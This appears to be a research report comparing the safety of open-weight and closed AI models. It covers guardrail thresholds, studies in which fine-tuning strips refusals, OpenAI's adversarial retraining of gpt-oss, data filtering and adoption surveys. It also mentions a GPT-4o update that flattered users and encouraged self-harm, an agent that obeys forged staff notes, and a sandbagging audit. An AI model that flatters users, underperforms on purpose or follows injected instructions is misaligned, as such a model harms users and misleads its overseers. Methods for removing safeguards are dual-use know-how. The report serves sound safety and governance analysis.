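False alarms matter so much because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose a company receives a million requests, 0.1% of them harmful, and its guardrail catches 85% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, and the 85% is high compared with Reflection's results. The guardrail would catch 850 of the 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly flag 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 60 flagged requests would be harmful.

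The broadband company receives 10,000 messages a day, so a million requests take 100 days to arrive. Its reviewers would get about 508 flagged messages a day, eight or nine of them real attempts at fraud. Checking them at two minutes each would take 17 hours a day. After dozens of false alarms in a row, a tired reviewer may well approve a real attempt, a problem that administrators call alert fatigue. The company could have the guardrail refuse every flagged message automatically, but it would turn away about 500 honest customers a day.

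Accuracy hides all of this. The guardrail in the example classifies 95% of requests correctly, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

The same effect occurs in real traffic, but it is milder. Górski and colleagues cite figures from the developers of Bielik Guard, another Polish guardrail, for the percentage of each model's flags on real user messages that were correct: 11.4% for a small Qwen3Guard model, 31.6% for a second rival and 77.7% for Bielik Guard. Harmful messages probably made up a few per cent of that traffic, many times the share in the example.

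### What local tuning changes

Many guardrails give each message a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The table adds two higher thresholds to the example, again with invented rates.

| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Flags that are right | Flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 850 | 150 | 49,950 | 1.7% | 508 |
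| 70% | 0.5% | 700 | 300 | 4,995 | 12% | 57 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 500 | 999 | 33% | 15 |

Moving from the first setting to the second lets through 150 more frauds and saves about 1,500 hours of review. If ordinary code caps each refund at £20, those frauds cost the broadband company at most £3,000, so the higher threshold is worth it. For messages from customers who may be about to harm themselves, the company should accept many more false alarms. It can set a different threshold for each category if the guardrail scores them separately.

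To choose a threshold, the company has to label a sample of its own messages, as Ovalle and colleagues advise. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about ten frauds, so the company would have to add known cases from its records. The sample also needs plenty of ordinary messages. When Górski and colleagues first set their thresholds on a test that contained almost no safe text, their guardrail flagged every safe message as crime. With a balanced sample, the false-alarm rate fell to 5.5%, but the guardrail missed more of the harmful prompts.

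Górski and colleagues raised Bielik Guard's F1 on a Polish cyberbullying test from 8.8 to 43.8 by changing only its thresholds. On another test, their own model's apparent lead disappeared once they tuned both models, so buyers should distrust any comparison between a tuned guardrail and an untuned one.

Help Net Security's *OpenGuardrails* describes how one open-source project handles tuning. According to its chief executive, customers start with a one-week trial using default settings and only the most serious categories, and each department then adjusts its own thresholds. One business that uses AI to handle complaints flags only the worst insults, while a youth counselling service makes its check for self-harm very sensitive. This account comes from the vendor and doesn't include detection rates from before and after tuning.

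Adjusting the threshold works less well for guardrails that reason in writing before they give a verdict, because their scores cluster near 0 and 1. When Ovalle and colleagues lowered the permitted false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 31.0% of harmful replies instead of 63.7%. A company may do better to rewrite its policy and test again.

Publishing the weights helps with tuning because a company that runs the model itself can read its scores. *Poly-Guard* notes that many closed services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return a verdict without a score. But a vendor could easily provide scores without releasing the weights, so tuning is a weaker argument for publication than the discovery of contamination.

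### Whether publication helps attackers rehearse

The main objection to publishing a guardrail is that attackers can test attacks on their own copy without being observed. With a closed service, the vendor receives every attempt and can notice a pattern and suspend the account. Because attacks developed on open models can also work on closed ones, publication might also weaken systems that don't use the published guardrail.

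Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that sharing defences may cause "short-term pain" but makes them much harder to get around in the long run. The long-run benefit comes only if someone improves the guardrail and companies install the new version.

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) showed on three commercial systems that outsiders can also imitate closed guardrails. Secrecy therefore delays determined attackers more than it stops them. Robert Trager, who supports publication, told Nolan that he and his colleagues had accidentally found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

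The delay may still be useful, since it gives a vendor time to spot the attacker. A company with a published guardrail can keep some of that advantage by not disclosing its own policy, thresholds and additional checks, so that an attacker's copy behaves differently from the real system. It loses this advantage if it leaves everything at the default settings.

None of these tests measured how much more often attackers beat a published guardrail than a closed one, so the size of the risk is unknown. The tests show that many guardrails miss a large share of harmful prompts even when nobody has practiced attacking them, and outsiders could find this out largely because the models were public. That knowledge is probably worth more than secrecy for a refund agent, but the balance could easily be different for a guardrail that keeps people from getting help with a biological weapon, where a single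 successful attack might be catastrophic. A developer would have good reason to keep that kind of guardrail private and let vetted auditors test it.

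## Experiments on modifying open-weight models

Anyone who runs their own copy of a model can leave out the guardrails around it, so the only remaining protection is the safety training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders may deliberately remove this training to misuse the model, which mostly endangers third parties. A company may also endanger its own customers by accidentally weakening the training while fine-tuning the model for ordinary work.

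### Accidental loss during ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety by accident. They fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, with one pass through popular public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid. GPT-4 graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share graded 5, the most harmful.

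| Training data | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The closed model deteriorated more than the open one. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on its servers without seeing the weights, so secrecy did not protect those customers from this problem. However, a closed vendor has more ways to deal with the problem, since it can add safety examples to every customer's data and test the fine-tuned model before making it available.

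Deliberate attacks weakened safety much more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Training on 100 harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 91.8%, and an attack with ten examples cost less than $0.20. Ordinary fine-tuning left most refusals in place, which makes the loss of the others easier to miss.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Fraud was among the categories that consistently weakened most, which matters for a company whose agent handles refunds. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but that was still four times the original rate, and using 1,000 examples did no better.

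### Results on newer models

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on four newer open-weight models. They measured each model's average refusal rate for harmful requests across seven public tests, then fine-tuned it on harmless data from up to five fields.

| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
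| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, by about 23 percentage points on average, but the size of the change varied widely. Training on code barely affected Qwen3, while the smaller Llama model went from refusing 78.1% of harmful requests to 13.6%. The broadband company's old support chats are probably closer to the general instructions than to maths problems, so the company should expect a substantial drop in refusals, but it can't predict the size without testing.

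Seth and colleagues work for Lexsi Labs, which makes a library of repair tools, so they have some interest in finding damage. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), from Canada's National Research Council, provides the most useful check on their results. The researchers fine-tuned four models on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then declined. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, one Qwen model was safer, and only the smallest Llama model was less safe on average.

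Qi and colleagues and Seth and colleagues trained for a single pass, so they may have tested the models when they were close to their least safe. A company that keeps training until the model is best at its task, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues think most would, might reduce safety less. But the later improvement may not mean that the model's judgement has recovered. Qi and colleagues found that longer training didn't always make models more harmful, and suspected that the model had become too specialised to give competent harmful answers.

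The safety measurements in these experiments are not very reliable. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues had trained on multiple-choice questions answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. It may also have missed harmful answers, since it caught only about a fifth of harmful prompts in Young's guardrail test. In Seth and colleagues' study, one medical version of Llama refused 79.5% of requests on one public test and 22.1% on another. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the training set-up.

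*DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies underestimated the danger of training for a specific task, because they used cautious settings and models that were unusually safe to begin with. Overall, the evidence supports a real risk of accidentally losing safety behavior, but it doesn't establish a standard figure for that risk.

### What a company should test after fine-tuning

General safety tests can miss the loss of safety that matters most to a particular company. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, which many companies would accept. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending decisions, the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. All the percentages for this test are multiples of 1/24, so it probably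 used only about 24 prompts. That would still be an increase from 16 such answers to 23.

The model had performed badly on these prompts before anyone fine-tuned it. A company that tested only the fine-tuned version might blame its own training for every failure, and if it tested only the original, it might not discover how much worse the model had become. The broadband company should therefore run the same forged staff notes through both versions. If 10 of 500 notes get a refund from the original model and 60 from the fine-tuned one, the company knows that its fine-tuning caused most of the problem.

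Organisations may also inherit damage from someone else's fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that public sites supply models that others have already fine-tuned, and that organisations may reuse them without repeating the original safety training. The original developer's safety results don't apply to such models.

Access to the weights helps with repairs. Several methods in SafeTune compare the fine-tuned weights with those of the original and a safer reference model, then adjust the fine-tuned weights directly. One quick repair of this kind raised the badly damaged Llama coding model's refusal rate from 13.6% to 68.0%, and a method that needed more training raised it to 99.1%. But a refusal rate can also rise because a model has become useless, and one repair cut another model's score on maths problems to zero.

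The lending model was not fully repaired, though a company that looked only at its refusal rate would think it was. After two repairs, the model refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning, and its decisions had improved. But it still cited protected characteristics in 83.3% of answers to the lending prompts, compared with 66.7% originally.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

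Developers usually test the model they intend to release, but outsiders can modify it the day it is released. In a 2026 paper on open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of language models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

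Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore attacked its own model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They made three altered versions:

- one that no longer refused unsafe requests
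- one with extra training in biology and the use of a web browser
- one with extra training in hacking, using 264 security puzzles from competitions.

They compared these with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. They also compared the biology version with three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

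The first version refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. On a test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the biology version scored above human experts. The biology version fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the DeepSeek model with a browser.

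Extra training in hacking did little to improve gpt-oss. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of it. In simulated computer networks, all the models scored zero unless the testers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

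OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it might add slightly to what people could already do in biology but wouldn't significantly advance the most dangerous abilities. It based this conclusion on how little the model could do once its refusals were removed. The refusals offered practically no protection against a capable attacker.

This was a serious test, though the company that ran it also wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did. They at least stated what kind of attacker they assumed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave this unclear,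 which makes their results hard to interpret or compare.

The conclusion applies only to gpt-oss and to what was available in 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" threshold. A developer that releases a more capable model has to repeat the test.

### Filtering the training data

If outsiders can remove refusals so easily, a developer might do better to prevent the model from learning dangerous information in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter worked in two stages:

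1. A program searched each training document for terms associated with biological threats. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which were more than 90% of the total.
2. A small classifier read the rest and decided which to keep. In their stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped this stage and removed every document the first stage had caught.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of the dangerous topics with harmless questions on related biology, and the filtered models knew much less than the unfiltered model. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

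O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the knowledge that filtering had removed from their training data. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models also still lacked this knowledge after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, whereas a leading alternative safeguard quickly stopped working. Filtering may therefore protect against both deliberate and accidental changes.

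This is the best result so far for a safeguard inside an open-weight model, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The attacker in OpenAI's test could use far more computing power. The models were also small and deliberately undertrained compared with commercial ones, and knowing facts about biology isn't the same as being able to make a weapon.

The main limitation is that a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each paper's summary. The models did much worse when filtering was combined with circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues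 note that if dangerous information is easy to find with a search tool, people could find it without the model too, so the model may add little.

This limitation can be useful for a closed model, because the developer could use a private database to give the information only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. A developer that publishes the weights cannot restrict access this way.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. A model can still learn a great deal from half the data, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues got different results. Casper and colleagues think success may depend on the details of the filter, which developers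 rarely publish.

Filtering seems to work best for whole areas of science. According to Casper and colleagues, it doesn't give lasting protection against general tendencies such as toxic language, and nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It also wouldn't help the broadband company deal with forged staff notes, because its model pays out a refund by following an instruction it should have ignored, not by using dangerous knowledge.

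### Why tamper-resistant training is unreliable

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like a method that works on a finished one. Tamper-resistant training is meant to be such a method, but it has mostly failed because the dangerous knowledge is usually still in the model. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to delete knowledge, tend to hide it instead. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated some of the best methods.

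Success on one model is also weak evidence of success on another. Seth and colleagues tested methods for protecting a model's safety during fine-tuning, including one designed to resist tampering. Several, including the tamper-resistant one, barely improved on having no protection and didn't carry over between model families. O'Brien and colleagues left the same tamper-resistant method out of their comparison because earlier studies had found that it resisted attacks poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

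A defence can also look stronger than it is if its developer tests it against only a few attacks. After release, attackers can try as many methods as they like on their own machines, and one success is enough for a version without the safeguards to spread. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this difficult. That may still deter casual misuse, but a company shouldn't assume that a "tamper-resistant" safeguard will survive.

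### Recalling a model and installing fixes

A closed vendor can withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, in April 2025, and restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. It could remove the files from Hugging Face or publish a better version, but existing copies would all keep working, and each deployer would have to install the replacement.

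The GPT-4o episode also shows the drawback of a hosted model. OpenAI controlled which version everyone used, so it could give everyone both the faulty update and the correction. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model would have received neither.

This is a considerable advantage for a careful deployer. The broadband company can spend a month testing one version on real complaints, without sending them to a vendor, and know that customers will get exactly that version.

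But an unchanging version also keeps its flaws until someone at the company installs a correction. A company that does this promptly may well be safer with its own copy, while one that installs a model and never updates it would probably be better off with a competent vendor.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Because a developer can't reverse an open release, it has to make most of its safety decisions beforehand. The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 for Concordia AI and Z.AI tells developers of the most capable open-weight models how to do this. They should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and sort it into one of three zones:

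| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people strip or retrain the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with additional precautions | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or offer a hosted version while evaluating the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

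The thresholds should be stricter than for closed models, since the developer can't monitor users or cut them off. To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope with the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This is sensible given how little anyone can measure, but it also makes it easy for a developer that is keen to publish to choose green. If a model turns out after its release to belong in the red zone, the framework includes only measures that others, such as the sites that host it, can take.

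Tse and colleagues use Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because it had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access through its own service and published the weights on 28 August.

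There were good reasons for caution. By Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, slightly ahead of the leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). On a test of exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4, more than double the previous version's 24.4 but still behind both closed models. A year earlier, gpt-oss had seemed safe to release partly because it was poor at hacking, and Z.AI could no longer make that argument about its own model.

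A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying an open release. That is progress, since none of the ten popular open-weight models from 2025 that Casper and colleagues examined had documents mentioning a staged release. But Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, so this praise isn't independent.

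It is less clear how much safer the delay made the published model. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.AI spent the two weeks on additional safety evaluation. Z.AI said it had protected the model by screening risky requests, monitoring its work and training it to reject malicious tasks. The first two work on Z.AI's servers, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Further training can remove safeguards like the third.

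The strongest argument for the delay is that the security partners had two weeks in which they could use GLM-5.3 to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers had their own copies. Tse and colleagues don't report how many flaws the partners found or repaired, and two weeks is very little time for open-source maintainers who already have a months-long backlog of AI-generated reports.

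## Surveys and usage data from companies

A company that runs its own copy of a model can test it for a month, look inside it and refuse updates it hasn't checked, but this makes customers safer only if the company actually does these things. Surveys and traffic data from 2026 leave little doubt that open models are popular, but contain much less evidence about whether the people who choose them trust their safety or check it.

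### The Mozilla and SlashData survey

In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

Of the developers who used open models, 51% had one in production, meaning live use in a finished product, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Of everyone surveyed, about 40% had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one.

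The gap is widest in large companies. Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% in businesses with up to 50 employees to 73% in those with more than 1,000. For open models it stayed between 53% and 57%. SlashData concludes that a lack of money or expertise can't be holding open models back, since large companies have more of both. One possible reason for the gap is that large companies require paperwork that closed vendors already have. Mozilla lists security certification and a promise not to keep customers' data among the things closed vendors include by default.

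Mozilla's report also gives the difficulties that 1,411 developers named:

| Difficulty with open models | Developers who named it |
|---|---|
| Cost of computing and infrastructure | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |

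The 26% covers three different worries, so a developer who thinks a model is unsafe gives the same answer as one waiting for the legal department to approve it. The figure ranges from 18% in Greater China, where 89% of developers use open models, to 39% in South Asia. But these worries don't seem to drive many developers away. Those who had stopped using open models named compliance about as often as those who still used them. The main difference was that former users named more operational problems.

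Mozilla's support for open-source AI could have biased the report, though it published the production gap prominently. A bigger limitation is that the survey counts developers rather than companies, and may count someone who tried an open model once on a laptop as a user. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, based on a 2025 survey with the Mozilla Foundation, covers organisations instead. It found that 63% of respondents' organisations used an open-source AI model, as did 72% of those in the technology industry.

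### Traffic through Vercel and OpenRouter

Usage data don't depend on what people remember or choose to report. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' applications to many different models. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The figures for April to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August spending figure comes from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

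| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | Not given |
| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

By October the share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026). There was a similar rise on OpenRouter, another service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows open-weight models going from 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, though closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending.

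The data from these services cover only the traffic that customers send through them, and OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market". A bank with a direct contract with OpenAI doesn't show up, and neither does a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers. Customers who use a gateway probably also care more than most about switching models and cutting costs. Vercel's August index counts only four open-weight developers, all Chinese, so it presumably leaves out models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

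Token share is also a poor guide to how many companies use open-weight models. In June, when these models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran any of them in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Agents explain much of the difference, because they send their earlier work back to the model at every step. On OpenRouter in October, the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens and the average human one about 3,500. If nine companies each sent 1,000 human requests of that size to a closed model, and a tenth company sent 1,000 agent requests to an open one, the open model would handle 73% of the tokens.

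Price seems to explain most of the growth. Vaughan-Nichols calculates that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open model on Vercel's gateway in August. Vercel says its customers first decide how capable a model the task needs and then choose on price. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the company's cheapest model, had the most traffic in July, and much of DeepSeek's growth came from consumer-facing work such as personal assistants.

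The most important limitation of the traffic data for the argument about trust is that gateway customers don't need to download anything. If the broadband company sent its complaints to DeepSeek through Vercel, the model would run on someone else's servers and the company would have only black-box access, as it would with a closed model. It could download and examine the weights separately, but the traffic data wouldn't show whether it did. Companies that run their own copies are best placed to use white-box access, but the gateway data doesn't cover those copies.

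### The estimate that three providers handle 88% of use

A much-quoted figure seems to contradict the gateways' data. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' production use of language models through APIs (application programming interfaces, which let a company's software send requests to a hosted model). Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, argues that an outage, price rise or regulatory action at one of a few closed developers would affect every business that depends on it, and that open weights let outsiders test safety claims. He is the AI governance lead at Reflection, which develops open-weight models and stands to gain if companies leave those three providers.

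Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) made the estimate in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, for which they surveyed about 500 US decision-makers for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. They put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in showing that company in the lead.

Tully and colleagues asked respondents how much of their AI work used each model, weighted the answers by the size of each company's use and checked the results against published accounts. They call the 88% a share of usage, but say in a footnote that the shares approximate dollars spent. Shares of spending and usage can differ greatly when prices are so unequal. If three closed providers took 88% of the money and everyone else charged an eighth as much per token, the three would handle only about half of the tokens.

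Both sides can quote accurate figures from Menlo Ventures' update, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). The same three providers have 95% of enterprise API spending. Open models have 4% of spending but 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier. That usage share is still far below their share on the gateways, perhaps because Menlo covers a wider range of companies.

The shares of individual providers are less certain. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a January 2026 survey of 100 of the world's largest companies by a16z, put OpenAI's share of their spending on AI models at about 56%. Less than two months earlier, Menlo had put it at 27%. The two venture capital firms surveyed different companies and may have counted different kinds of spending, but the gap is still a reason for buyers not to rely heavily on either number.

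### The reasons companies give

Spending may reflect habit or a good sales team as much as trust, so it helps to look at buyers' stated reasons. In its announcement of the 2026 survey, Mozilla reports that developers' top reasons for choosing models were cost and privacy. It also cites SlashData's findings that 31% of buyers prioritise licensing terms and 26% prioritise ownership. A company can get all of these benefits without anyone inspecting the model. The broadband company could keep every customer's billing records on its own machines and still have an agent that treats forged staff notes as real.

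Buyers also give security as a reason to choose closed models. The Decoder reports that more than a third of the companies in a16z's survey preferred closed models, and that their technology chiefs cited faster improvement, a shortage of in-house talent and data security. Buyers who cite security can evidently mean either keeping data away from vendors or leaving it with a vendor that has a larger security team. The same survey found that trust in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had grown significantly over two years. This is the most direct measure of trust in any of these surveys, and it favours closed developers. But it measures executives' confidence, which may have grown simply because nothing had gone badly wrong at their own companies.

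In Menlo's older surveys, companies gave their reasons for switching models. In 2024, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance (quoted in Willison, 2024). By mid-2025, 61% cited performance, 36% price and 22% security and compliance, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. Safety may have become less important to buyers as models improved, but the category had also changed from "safety" to "compliance", which could explain some of the fall. Neither survey had a question specifically about switching between open and closed models.

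The Open Source Initiative lists auditability first among the reasons companies adopt open models, ahead of privacy, security and control, and adds that cost explains a significant share of the growth. None of these surveys gives a figure for auditability, so they don't support ranking it first. It may well be important to banks and hospitals, whose regulators ask how a system works, but not to most users.

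A survey of organisations in the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, is one of the few to treat safety as a subject of its own. Spisak, Greco and colleagues received 110 responses for 2024, about half of them from enterprises. On average, respondents rated safety's importance to their applications at about eight out of ten. Their main motives were legal, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction. But even these supporters of open AI didn't trust the existing benchmarks, and their most common request was for better safety tests. Meta and IBM, which both release open models, led the group behind the survey.

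### What members of an online community value

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community for running open models on one's own computer, where people raise topics unprompted rather than choosing from a survey's list. They collected discussions from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

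Members valued reliability, privacy and low running costs. One complained that unannounced changes to a hosted model had broken their work, and another used models in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on a local machine. A third calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. The main deterrents were difficult setup and the better performance of closed models.

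Members mostly talked about safety as something to get away from. They compared a model limited by safety filters to a dull knife, and many liked open models because they could use versions without the filters. They generally saw little risk in letting anyone fine-tune a model, since they thought bad actors would exist whatever developers released. These users' adoption of open models is evidence that they want to decide for themselves what is safe, and some want fewer safeguards than a company's customers would.

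The community did examine what people published. Members pointed out when somebody seemed to have picked flattering benchmarks, and they ran their own tests and reported the models that failed. When volunteers released compressed versions of a model without checking the quality, others pooled their results to find out how much the quality had dropped. This is the kind of public scrutiny Raymond hoped for, but the examples mostly concern performance and compatibility.

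Members disagreed about the value of training data and code. Some insisted that a model wasn't open source without them. Others thought they were of little use to people who couldn't afford to retrain the model, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless". Another member would trust files from Hugging Face or GitHub but not from "a random torrent", which is sensible but relies on trusting the distributor instead of inspecting the file.

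Lee and colleagues chose discussions with many comments, and a single researcher did all the qualitative coding, so the study can't show how common each view was. The participants also included hobbyists who were accountable to no one. A company with customers and a legal department might weigh the same considerations quite differently.

### Whether companies inspect what they deploy

None of these surveys reports how many companies examined a model's code, training data or weights before deploying it, and no other published survey seems to have done so. The closest figure is from Mozilla's survey, in which 18% of developers had difficulty evaluating or comparing models. They had presumably tried, but they may have been comparing speed or accuracy. DevRev, a software company, built its own open benchmark for business agents, and Gillin quotes its head as saying that open-weight models were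 almost as accurate as the leading closed ones. DevRev tested the models carefully, but it could have done so with black-box access, and an accurate agent may still be unsafe, for example if it pays out on a forged note.

*The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) argues that cost, privacy and control are driving adoption of open-weight models, while many organisations fail to address the risks. Indirect evidence from Vercel's gateway makes this plausible. Among teams that ran more than ten million tokens through it in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix. In July, 81% of tokens went to models that hadn't been on the gateway six months earlier. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November, models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks.

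If a model loses half of its traffic every six weeks, the public has very little time to inspect it while it is widely used. Public inspection often took years to find flaws in open-source software. Even the first round of the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging audit took 160 person-hours, about four weeks of work for one person. In four weeks, the model would lose more than a third of its traffic.

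A company can switch models quickly and still be careful. If it has turned its past incidents into automatic tests, as RAMPART allows, it can run them on a new model in an afternoon. Gateway customers also probably switch faster than most, because changing models through a gateway takes one line of code. But someone has to write the tests and read the results, and people often neglect checks even when software prompts them. According to Mozilla's announcement, users approve an AI agent's requests by default up to 93% of the time.

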